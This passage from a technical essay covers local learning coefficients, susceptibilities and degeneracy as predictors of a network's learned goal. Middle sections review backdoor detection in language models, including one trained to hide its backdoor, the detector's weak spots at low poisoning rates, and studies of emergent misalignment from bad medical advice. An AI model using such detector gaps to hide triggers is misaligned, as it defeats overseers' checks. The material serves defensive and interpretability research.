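Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, give the general definition. Let $q'$ be any data distribution and $L'$ the average loss on it. Choose a part $V$ of the network's weights and hold the rest at their trained values. The volume of settings of $V$ near the trained ones whose loss $L'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the trained network's then shrinks roughly as

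$$\varepsilon^{\lambda(w^*;\,V,\,q')}.$$

If $V$ includes all the weights, this exponent is the data-refined LLC. If $V$ is a single component and $q'$ is the training distribution, it is the weight-refined LLC. One can also restrict $V$ to a component and use a different distribution for $q'$ at the same time.

In the network $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$, where $x_3$ is always 0 in training, the ordinary LLC is 1/2 and the weight-refined LLC of $b$ alone is 0. Suppose that in new data $x_3$ varies independently of $x_1$ and its correct coefficient is 0.8. For a network with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.8$, the data-refined LLC is 1, and the LLC of $b$ alone on the new data is 1/2. Both values are higher than in training because the new data constrain $b$, which the training data do not.

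When the coin has been moved, running the network on the new levels is still the better test. A refined coefficient is more useful for questions we can't answer from the outputs, such as which part of the network produces them.

### Attention heads in a small transformer

Wang and colleagues applied the refined coefficients to a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads each. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Others, which the researchers called multigram heads, had mostly memorized common combinations of three or four tokens.

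A standard clustering algorithm, applied to the curves of each head's weight-refined LLC over training, produced clusters that matched the types of head. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more combinations tended to have higher coefficients, while heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, had lower ones.

Measuring the coefficients on different data separated heads that looked alike on the training distribution. Because computer code is very repetitive but contains fewer of the memorized combinations, the researchers predicted that the coefficients of induction heads would rise on code and those of multigram heads would fall, and both did. Two induction heads had almost identical coefficients on the training data, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Removing that head's output most harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which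 supports the interpretation that it had specialized in code-like patterns.

They also used text generated by a one-layer model as the new data, since such a model can learn only simple combinations of tokens. On this text, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads fell late in training, which suggested that the heads were shifting from simple combinations to another function. Further tests supported this. One head handled different combinations at step 8,500 than at step 50,000, by which time it was helping a second-layer head match nested brackets.

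This is good evidence that the coefficients carry information about internal structure. But the researchers can't guarantee that the individual values are accurate, and claim only to have reason to trust the relative order of the estimates. They also needed the whole curve over training to sort the heads confidently, so a single measurement of a finished network would be less informative.

### When the network is not at a minimum

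The definition of the LLC assumes that no nearby setting has a lower loss than the trained one. Training pushes a network towards such a minimum of the training loss, but not of the loss on other data. If the correct response to $x_3$ in the example is 0 instead of 0.8, the trained network is not at a minimum of the new loss, and the sampler that estimates the LLC moves towards settings with lower loss. The average loss along the walk is then below the starting loss, so the estimate is negative.

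Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the effect for a loss that is a pure slope with gradient $g$. If $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull that keeps the sampler near the trained weights, the estimate is

$$-\frac{(n\beta)^2\,\|g\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

With $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 500$, values that researchers have used on small transformers, a slope of 0.8 gives −12.8. An exact calculation for the example, which includes the upward curve of the loss, gives −9.6 (with $x_1$ and $x_3$ both of mean square 1). The coefficient at the minimum is 1, but even a network with $b = 0$, which is at the minimum, gets an estimate of only 0.17 because the pull is five times as strong as the loss.

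An alternative formula multiplies the variance of the loss along the walk by $(n\beta)^2$, so it needs no reference loss and can't be negative. But a slope also produces variance, and in the example the formula gives 7.4, which is no closer to 1. Cai states that away from a minimum, the result depends on how far the sampler is allowed to move and is not an estimate of the coefficient. Evaluating the loss on small batches also adds noise to the variance. In one experiment with handwritten digits, this noise made up 77.5% of the raw figure partway through training, and Cai's method subtracts it.

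Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, avoid the problem by comparing each altered network's predictions with the original network's predictions instead of the correct outputs. This guarantees that the original is at a minimum on any data, but the measure no longer depends on whether the original's predictions are right. In the example, the coefficient on the new data becomes 1 whether $b$ is 0, 0.8 or −2.

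### Susceptibilities

A related method asks what would happen to the network if the training data changed slightly. Suppose a small share $h$ of the data comes from a new distribution $q'$ and the rest from $q$. The average loss becomes

$$L_h = L + h\,(L' - L).$$

Let $A(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the response to a particular input. Its average over the posterior is

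$$\langle A\rangle_h = \frac{\int A(w)\,e^{-n\beta L_h(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw}{\int e^{-n\beta L_h(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw}.$$

Differentiating the numerator brings down a factor of $-n\beta(L'-L)$, and differentiating the denominator subtracts the product of the two averages. At $h = 0$ this leaves

$$\frac{d\langle A\rangle_h}{dh} = -n\beta\,\bigl[\langle A\,(L'-L)\rangle - \langle A\rangle\langle L'-L\rangle\bigr] = -n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,\;L'-L).$$

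Dividing by $n\beta$ gives the susceptibility $\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(A,\,L'-L)$. One can therefore predict the effect of new data without retraining, by sampling weights around the existing network and recording how $A$ and the loss on the new data vary together.

The model $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3$ again serves as an example, with $x_3 = 0$ in training, a standard normal prior on $b$, $n = 10^6$ samples and $\beta = 1$. In the new data, $x_1 = 0$, $x_3 = 1$ and the correct output is 1. The quantity $A$ is $b$, the response to $x_3$. The new loss is $\tfrac12(b-1)^2$ plus a constant, and its covariance with $b$ is −1, so $\chi = 1$. The average response should therefore rise by $nh$, while the exact posterior average is $nh/(1+nh)$.

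| Share of new data | Predicted response | Exact response |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 million | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.5 |
| One in 100,000 | 10 | 0.91 |

The training loss doesn't constrain $b$, but the susceptibility correctly predicts that the new data would change it. However, the linear prediction is already wrong by a factor of two when the new data amount to a single sample. Directions that the training data leave free respond most strongly to new data, so the linear prediction fails soonest along them.

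### From three million parameters to billions

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied susceptibilities to the same kind of two-layer model. For each attention head, the quantity $A$ was the excess loss when only that head's weights vary. They calculated one susceptibility per head for each token in a text, which gave each token a list of 16 numbers. They then looked for the combinations of heads along which these lists varied most. The first combination accounts for about 96% of the variance and the second for 2%, but the second separates tokens that repeat an earlier sequence from other tokens, and induction heads from other heads.

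In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated 780,000 such lists for Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They found clusters of tokens that correspond to hundreds of patterns, from basic syntax to the conventions of particular fields. About half of these clusters match features that a different interpretability method found in a somewhat larger model, which makes the clusters less likely to be artifacts of the sampling.

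Ji and colleagues report that LLC and susceptibility methods have since been applied to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a network that scores another model's answers), but they doubt that the estimates at this scale describe the neighborhood of the trained network. They found that the sampler, with the usual settings, moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. If the pull toward the trained weights is made strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflect little except the prior.

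They therefore confined the sampler to weights that preserve the predictions and tested it on Pythia-1B, prompted to close nested brackets. For each of the 144 components at 154 stages of training, they compared the curvature of the loss with the damage from disabling the component. Changes in the two were moderately correlated (median 0.51), but much of the correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it was less informative about which component had changed.

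### Choosing data to obtain a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data alters a network, one can also run the calculation backwards. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Let $\chi$ be a table with a row for each quantity of interest and a column for each kind of training example. A small change $dh$ in the mix of examples changes the quantities by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$ (leaving out the factor $n\beta$). To obtain a desired change, they use the smallest adjustment that produces it,

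$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when $\chi$ isn't square. If no mix of the available examples affects a quantity, this method can't change it.

They first tried to control the formation of induction heads. They scored training tokens by the second combination that Baker and colleagues had found, then retrained the model with the loss on strongly induction-related tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They did four runs for each multiplier. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4 they formed earlier, and models trained with 4 often had three, compared with one or sometimes two in the ordinary models.

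The result confirms that the scores pick out the right tokens, though a model would be unlikely to learn induction without the examples that reward it. Other patterns also changed somewhat. Scoring the tokens took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

### Two ways to check parentheses

The second experiment is much closer to the problem of the moved coin. It uses the parentheses task from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues. Two rules, checking the nesting and counting the parentheses, both fit every training string but disagree on unseen strings such as "))((". Wang and Murfet wanted to control which rule a network learns by adding only strings on which both rules agree.

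They took 30 of the existing networks and measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training strings. The three networks that most often rejected the unseen strings stood for nesting, and the three that least often did so stood for counting. If the two rows of the table have equal length and are at right angles, the calculation reduces to giving each string a weight proportional to

$$\chi^{\text{count}} - \chi^{\text{nest}}.$$

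A string that raises the LLC of counting more than that of nesting should push training towards nesting, because the posterior puts more probability on the solution with the lower LLC when losses are equal.

Two kinds of string stood out, and the nesting and counting rules reject both. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses, as in "(())))", and should raise the LLC of nesting. "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other and tend to have too many closing ones early on, as in "))()", and should raise the LLC of counting.

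The researchers replaced 36,600 of the incorrect strings in the 200,000-string training set with almost-nested strings. In a second version, they removed 67,100 incorrect strings and added four copies each of about 19,000 almost-equal strings. They trained 100 new networks on each dataset and tested them on the unseen kind of string, which the nesting rule classifies correctly and the counting rule does not.

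| Training data | Change in LLC, nesting networks | Change in LLC, counting networks | Mean accuracy on unseen strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Large rise | Almost none | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Large fall | Small fall | 0.497 |

With the first change, all 100 networks learned to count, even though no added string distinguishes the rules. The second change shifted the networks towards nesting, but more weakly. Wang and Murfet think the second effect was weaker because almost-equal strings were already more common, with about 3,700 in 100,000 random strings compared with 500 almost-nested ones.

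### Did the coefficient predict the outcome?

It predicted the correct direction both times, but the second time for the wrong reason. The almost-equal strings should have made counting more complex, but they made both rules simpler, nesting more than counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a linear prediction.

Another possible reason is that a susceptibility isn't quite the change in the LLC. It measures how the average of the old loss changes when the data changes, while the LLC on the new dataset uses the average of the new loss. These averages can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a model has a single weight with loss $\tfrac12 w^2$, and a quarter of the data now has loss $\tfrac52 w^2$ instead, which doubles the overall curvature. With $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 500$, the average of the old loss, times $n\beta$, falls from 0.083 to 0.071,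 but the LLC estimate rises from 0.083 to 0.143.

The coefficient did not predict how many networks would learn each rule. Suppose we treat the mean accuracy as the share of networks that learned nesting and count each string as one sample. Then odds of $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ match the original 31% only if the coefficients differ by about 0.07. A difference of 1 would give odds of 200,000 to one, so nearly all networks should have learned the same rule. The posterior formula is therefore useful here for predicting the direction of a change's effect, and the hypothesis that gradient descent follows the formula has not been tested more precisely than that.

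The shifts are also in tension with the proof that $\lambda$ depends only on the support. Both new datasets contain only strings that could already occur in training, so if a network could give every correct answer with certainty, making some strings more common would leave its exact coefficient unchanged. (Networks like these never reach complete certainty, so the proof doesn't strictly apply.) The shifts are more likely to reflect volume at a finite tolerance, which does depend on how often each input occurs. They are no less useful for steering, but the experiment therefore supports the estimated LLC more than the theoretical one.

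A simpler explanation might work as well. Almost-nested strings are hard cases for a network that checks nesting imperfectly, so adding many of them could drive training towards counting regardless of the volumes. It would be useful to compare against strings selected by their loss in nesting networks, without sampling weights, but Wang and Murfet don't report this comparison.

The method also required the unseen strings at the start, because the researchers used them to choose the networks that stood for each rule.

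### Detecting unusual mechanisms

A defender can use the same sampling to judge one input at a time. Keenan and colleagues assume the defender has a trained network and a small set of trusted inputs, but no examples of the trigger. They sample weights around the trained ones and, at each step, record the loss on the new input and on every trusted input, treating the network's original answer as correct. If the new input uses the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones, its loss should rise and fall with theirs, so a low correlation is a warning that it may use different ones.

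The tests covered fine-tuned language models and image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor. For images, the score rises when the attack is blocked and falls when accuracy is lost, with 0.5 meaning no net benefit and 1 being perfect. For the other tests, the score is the probability that a random anomalous input looks more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Test | Correlation method | Best alternative |
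|---|---|---|
| Image backdoors, 5% of training data poisoned | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Image backdoors, 0.1% poisoned | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Language model triggered by a user's profession | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Language model trained to hide its backdoor | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Unfamiliar photos similar to CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The language-model results are impressive, particularly for the model trained to hide its backdoor. Training had disguised the internal activity that the other detectors rely on, but not how the loss responds to changes in the weights. In a model trained on arithmetic, the method also separated a persona that answered correctly from one that always got the first digit wrong, using a trusted set that contained only the correct persona.

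The weak results matter more for rare divergence. At 0.1% poisoning, the advantage nearly vanished. Against one attack on a harder image dataset, two of the three versions of the method did no better than no defense. The image scores also use the best threshold for each method, which a defender who has never seen the attack couldn't choose. When 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger, one version's detection score fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

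An unusual mechanism also doesn't imply a wrong goal. In the linear CoinRun network with $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 500$, a new level with the coin at distance 2 and the end at distance 10 has a correlation of 0.13 with trusted levels where both are at distance 6. Another ordinary level has a correlation of 1, so the moved coin would raise an alarm. But the correlation is 0.13 for both the coin-seeking and the end-seeking solutions, because it depends on how the weights can vary and not on their values. In a deeper network, the moved coin might not raise an alarm, because an agent that has always run to the end and ignored the coin would use the same mechanism on the new level as on the old ones.

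### Known shifts and unknown triggers

These methods answer the objection that $\lambda$ cannot measure off-distribution behavior, but only for inputs that someone supplies. If the linear network has a fourth input, so that it computes $a\,x_1 + b\,x_3 + d\,x_4$, and $x_4$ is zero in both the training data and the new data, then the data-refined LLC is the same for every value of $d$. To detect the effect of $d$, someone would have to think of varying $x_4$ as well. Knowing what to vary is easy in hindsight for CoinRun, because Langosco and colleagues have already moved the coin. With a language model, an enormous number of things might differ after training, and a backdoor can depend on any one of them.

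Susceptibilities are also limited because they describe only the effect of a small initial shift towards new data. They can indicate that adding a few levels with a moved coin to the training set would change an agent a lot, which could help a developer decide what to add. But they can't reliably predict how an agent trained without such levels will behave when every level has a moved coin.

Keenan and colleagues' method comes closest to handling an unknown trigger, because it checks inputs as they arrive. That would be enough if the check finished before the network acted on the input. On a single high-end processor, it takes about 12 seconds per input for a language model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion, so the researchers suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags. Their method would then never check a trigger that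 the faster detector missed.

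## Assumptions under which degeneracy would predict the generalizing goal

When nobody can guess how the inputs will change after training, the training data are all there is to measure. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measured on them could still predict which goal a network will follow later, but only if several other things are true. The claim is that when two goals fit the training data equally well, a newly trained network will follow the one whose solution has the lower LLC, provided that:

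1. the two goals lie in regions with different LLCs, and no flat path connects them;
2. in the architecture at hand, the lower LLC goes with the same goal from task to task;
3. training selects regions roughly as the posterior does;
4. the machinery that produces the training behavior also produces the off-distribution behavior, and the network has no cheap way to switch between the two.

Someone who already has one network for each goal can measure both LLCs directly, so they don't need to assume that the order is consistent across tasks. They need that assumption to apply the result to a new task, where nobody has such networks.

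### How each assumption can fail

In the linear CoinRun network, the coin-seeking and end-seeking solutions lie on one line of exact fits rather than in separate regions. Every point on the line has an LLC of 1/2, and training can stop at any of them. Degeneracy can still favor one behavior when a path connects the solutions. In the silent-switch network, $f(x) = a\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + x_3)$, one can start at an active solution and lower $a$ to zero without changing the training loss, yet the posterior strongly favors silence. The prediction fails if the goal changes along the path but the LLC doesn't. To check for such a path, researchers could train a network for each goal, search for a low-loss path between them, and record the LLC and the behavior at points along it.

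A slight change in architecture can reverse the order of the LLCs. Adding a second output to the silent-switch network gave the active solutions the lower LLC. The regression and mouse experiments also differed in whether the solution with the lower LLC behaved better. To test how consistent the order is, researchers could measure the LLCs for the same pair of goals in many tasks and count how often it stays the same.

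Even in a small network, it is unclear whether all solutions with the lowest LLC use the same mechanism. Levine poses this as an open problem for modular addition, which networks can solve with sine and cosine waves, using a single frequency in each hidden unit. He asks whether, among the exact fits near such a solution, those with the lowest LLC all use one frequency per hidden unit. The smallest interesting case is addition modulo 5 with nine hidden units.

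Training may also favor different solutions than the posterior does. In the silent-switch network, gradient descent produced a strong response to the unseen input about 180 times as often as the posterior predicts. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that the link between the LLC and generalization is supported by experiments but has no theoretical guarantee. The direct test of whether training matches the posterior is to train many networks from random starts and compare the share that follows each goal with the posterior odds.

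Levine proposes a simple version of the coin problem for studying this choice. A network learns by imitation to step left or right along a line, and the coin is at the right-hand end except in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes. For linear policies, he writes, the input encoding determines which goal the network learns, regardless of the initial weights. For two-layer networks of finite width, the answer is unknown, even with two hidden units and $\varepsilon = 0$.

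A short calculation shows how the encoding can decide. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and let $x_2$ be a constant input $s$. The policy steps right when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive. If $\varepsilon = 0$, every training input is $(1, s)$ and the correct answer is always "right", so each gradient step on the logistic loss adds a positive multiple of $(1, s)$ to the weights. The total grows without limit and eventually swamps the starting weights. When the coin is on the left, the score is then a large positive multiple of

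$$(1, s)\cdot(-1, s) = s^2 - 1.$$

The network goes right if $s$ is above 1 and to the coin if $s$ is below 1. The LLC can't explain this choice, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow and so has no minimum at which to define an LLC unless one limits the size of the weights.

The assumption about shared machinery fails when a switch adds little complexity, as in the threshold network, where the LLC was 0 with or without the response to $x_3$. Experiments with planted backdoors show that large language models can learn a switch from a few hundred documents when doing so lowers the training loss. To measure how much complexity a switch adds when it doesn't lower the loss, one can force a network to learn a behavior only in a narrow setting and compare it with a network that was free to generalize. Researchers have done this for emergent misalignment.

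### A narrow and a general way to give bad advice

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn the narrow behavior of giving such advice and otherwise acting normally. In emergent misalignment, it also misbehaves on other subjects. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues forced a model to learn the narrow behavior and compared it with a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

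Researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, it gave bad advice in answer to medical questions about 60% of the time and misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. Mixing in good advice from other fields didn't confine the bad behavior to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. A ratio of 1 to 12 bad to good advice removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

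A direct penalty worked better. The researchers had GPT-4o write parallel examples of good and bad advice in other fields, such as finance. During fine-tuning, they penalized the KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ) between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model on these examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

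Some models trained with a weaker penalty also scored 0% on the general questions. But scaling up their fine-tuned weights revealed broad misalignment that the penalty had only suppressed. The comparison therefore used solutions in which scaling did not reveal it.

They made three pairs of narrow and general solutions, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. One pair used a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and the others used LoRA of rank 1 and rank 32. For each solution they measured the training loss after rescaling the fine-tuned weights to different sizes. They also added noise to the weights, replacing the original weights $x$ by

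$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon\,y,$$

where $y$ is at right angles to $x$. Finally, they removed the penalty from the narrow models and went on training.

| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to medical questions | About 60% | Up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
| Weight size with the lowest training loss | Smaller | Typically larger |
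| Training loss at that size | Lower | Higher |
| Rise in loss under noise | Smaller | Larger |
| Further training without the penalty | – | Becomes general |

The general solution was thus more efficient, in that it reached a lower loss with smaller weights, and it was more stable. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues reached the same conclusion using measures of efficiency and stability.

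The general solution fits the medical data better, which is surprising because the narrow one only has to leave answers on other subjects unchanged. One of the researchers suggested in reply to a reader that the narrow model has an imperfect internal check for medical questions, and that the check's occasional failures add a lot to the loss. Suppose the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.9, while the narrow one gives it 0.95 on 98% of questions and 0.01 on the rest. The narrow model's average probability is higher (0.93), but its average loss is 0.142 nats, compared with 0.105 for the general model.

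The reader was not convinced, because language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. An alternative explanation in the same discussion is that training reaches a good version of a simple policy sooner than a good version of a complicated one. The researchers had not yet measured the model's confidence in each answer, which would help decide between these explanations.

Another reader thought the broad generalization might come from how the data were made. GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and that instruction may be easier for a model to learn than a conditional rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports broad misalignment after fine-tuning on chemistry answers people had posted on StackOverflow. The most downvoted answers had a larger effect than the most upvoted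 ones.

### What this evidence supports

The experiment mainly supports the assumption about shared machinery. The model's answers to general questions changed along with its medical answers, even though the fine-tuning data contained no general questions. Keeping the general answers from changing with the medical ones made the fit worse and less stable. The same discussion includes a report that models need less data and training time to learn a change of personality than to learn an arbitrary condition, such as answering well only when given a password.

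However, the switch's added complexity did not come from extra parameters. Even a steering vector, which is the same for every prompt, could produce the narrow behavior, presumably by relying on the chat model's existing ability to recognize medical subjects. Counting parameters would therefore not have distinguished the two solutions.

The general solution had the advantage in all three pairs, which also gives some support for a consistent order. But these pairs came from one model and one kind of data. And the general solution was the harmful one, so a consistent preference for simple solutions would not by itself be reassuring.

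The evidence counts against the narrow and general solutions being in separate regions. When the researchers removed the penalty, further training moved the narrow models to the general solution. Gradient descent doesn't leave a true minimum unless noise pushes it out, so there was probably a downhill path, or at most a low barrier, between the two. The post doesn't report a test of whether a low-loss path connects them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also leaves it unclear whether the different learning schedules led to the same minimum or to different minima that all produce misalignment.

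One result is weak evidence against the idea that models learn the general solution because it is simpler. Turner, Soligo and colleagues also obtained narrow models by training repeatedly on very few examples, about 4 for rank-1 LoRA and 15 to 25 for rank 32. Simplicity should matter most when data are scarce, so one would expect these models to learn the general solution. The evidence is weak because these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some answered in Mandarin whenever they were misaligned.

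### Why these measures are not learning coefficients

The two solutions don't have equal loss, so their LLCs alone would not determine which one the posterior prefers. Suppose the general solution's loss is lower by 0.01 nats per example. Over 6,000 examples that adds up to 60 nats, which has the same effect on the posterior as an LLC difference of about 7. If each example has 100 tokens and the gap is 0.01 nats per token, the total is 6,000 nats, equivalent to an LLC difference of about 450. Gradient descent on the training loss is enough to explain why training reaches the general solution, so the result is little evidence about whether training follows the posterior.

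The size of the weights affects a Bayesian learner through the prior. If the prior is a normal distribution centered on the chat model's weights, a smaller change to those weights has a higher prior density, but more data doesn't increase that advantage.

The noise test measures average curvature. If $y$ is as large as $x$ and points in a random direction, the average rise in loss is approximately

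$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,\|x\|^2\,\bar h,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average second derivative over the directions of the noise. A solution with weights 1.5 times as large therefore loses 2.25 times as much, even if its loss surface is no steeper. The learning coefficient of a bowl, by contrast, depends neither on its steepness nor on its distance from the starting weights.

If the narrow solution isn't a minimum on the medical data alone, its LLC isn't defined there. Ji and colleagues' method would avoid this problem and could show whether the narrow solution is more complex, aside from its worse fit to the data.

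### Flatter networks that generalize worse

Studies of sharpness test a related idea on a larger scale. A solution is sharp if the loss rises quickly when the weights change, and many researchers have expected flat solutions to generalize better. The evidence depends heavily on the networks compared. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) cites one earlier study that found a strong correlation between flatness and generalization in most cases, and another that found it only for particular combinations of architecture and dataset.

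Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained image classifiers with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization, a method designed to find flat solutions. They used two measures of sharpness that don't change when the layers are rescaled. Networks trained with these techniques, including sharpness-aware minimization, were often sharper than networks trained without them. Yet they were often more accurate on test images and more robust, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

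Among the plain networks, flatter solutions had smaller gaps between training and test performance. There was no such pattern among networks trained with both augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization, so a correlation that holds within one training method can disappear or reverse across methods. Mason-Williams and colleagues think sharpness partly reflects how complex a function the network has learned. When they narrowed the gap between two classes in a small artificial task, the networks became sharper but still classified every test point correctly.

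*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that in some large vision models, sharper solutions had lower error on both ordinary and shifted test images. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) reports a similar result for nine fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The flatter versions consistently did worse on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photos.

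The CLIP result is weaker than it looks, because Abdollahpoorrostam measured sharpness on the shifted images themselves. If a network already gets most of those images wrong, changing its weights has less room to worsen its performance, so it may look flat because it performs poorly. These studies are good evidence against treating flatness as a general sign of robustness, but none of them measured the LLC, so they don't show whether it would do better.

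A more direct counterexample concerns simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length for a model $p$ and $N$ examples is

$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label because its predictions are imperfect. A complex model overtakes a simple one when $N$ exceeds the difference in $L$ divided by the difference in $D$. If the complex model takes 5,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per label, the crossing is at 50,000 examples. Unlike the penalty $\lambda \log n$, the cost of the model stays fixed as the data grow.

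The test task is to classify a handwritten digit as small or large. The digit's shape is a reliable clue, while its color is a simpler one that often works in training but can fail later. In a second version, each image also carries one of many watermarks that help predict the label in the training environments, but a network has to memorize them. With few examples, the theory predicts that a network will use color in the first version and shape in the second. More data should move it to shape in the first version and away from shape in the second.

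Marty and colleagues report that neural networks changed features in the predicted order. Preferring the simpler solution therefore led to the shortcut in one version of the task and protected against a shortcut in the other. Someone who concluded from the first version that simpler rules are fragile would have made the wrong prediction in the second. The result is still encouraging because a complexity measure predicted behavior under a distribution shift, although it did so for candidate solutions that the researchers already knew and that differed in training loss.

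### A test with the prediction made first

The parentheses experiment used LLCs to predict how a change in the training data would shift the outcome. Researchers could test the conditional claim directly by predicting which of two tied goals new networks will learn. The mouse-and-cheese grid would suit this test because researchers can compute an agent's choice in every possible arrangement.

The researchers would first train a reference network for each goal, using extra levels that separate "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner". They would then continue training both networks only on levels where the cheese is in the corner and both goals do equally well, because the extra levels may have produced mechanisms that ordinary training would not. If either network changes its goal during this training, as the narrow medical models did without their penalty, the goals don't occupy stable,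 separate regions.

Before measuring the reference networks, the researchers would check their sampler on networks with known LLCs. Hitchcock and Hoogland show how to compute exact LLCs in deep linear networks, both at settings where the LLC is as low as possible and at more typical ones. Cullen and colleagues derive formulas for shallow networks with quadratic units. The researchers would also need to fix the size of the neighborhood in advance, because *Almost Bayesian* points out that the LLC in practice involves a choice of scale. If the neighborhood around one goal's solution is large enough to include the other's, both will get the lower of the two coefficients.

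The researchers should then write down a prediction that most new networks will follow the goal with the lower LLC. They should also record predictions from measures that are easier to compute, such as weight size, curvature and description length. For language models, another measure to compare is the model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, this activity predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning. The LLC would add little if it predicted behavior no better than these other measures.

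In larger networks, we can probably test only the direction of the preference. With a million samples, a difference of 0.1 in the LLC gives odds of about 4 to 1, but LLC estimates for cheese-seeking mouse agents on corner levels had a spread of about 150. Testing the odds would require networks small enough to calculate the LLCs exactly.

The researchers would then train perhaps 100 new networks from random starts, using only the levels where the goals tie, and move the cheese. One trial would be weak evidence, so they would repeat it with different architectures, including some where the corner has the lower LLC and some where the cheese does. Otherwise, a rule that always predicted the corner could score just as well. With ten architectures, five of each kind, random guessing would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts and at least eight right about 5% of the time.

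Rescaling the inputs would be an especially informative test of whether the LLC determines which goal a network learns. Multiplying an input by a constant is equivalent to a smooth change of coordinates for the weights applied to it, so it can't change the exact LLC of either solution. But it can change what gradient descent learns, as it did in the linear CoinRun network and in the one-dimensional coin problem. If rescaling regularly changed the learned goal, the LLC could not be what determines the goal, even if it had predicted the outcome at the original scale.

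The last step is to vary the distribution shift. An LLC measured on the ordinary levels gives the same prediction whether the cheese moves one square, moves across the grid, or moves while the background also changes color. If the same network goes to the cheese after one change and to the corner after another, it somehow switches between the two goals depending on the input, and no ranking of the goals can predict both results.
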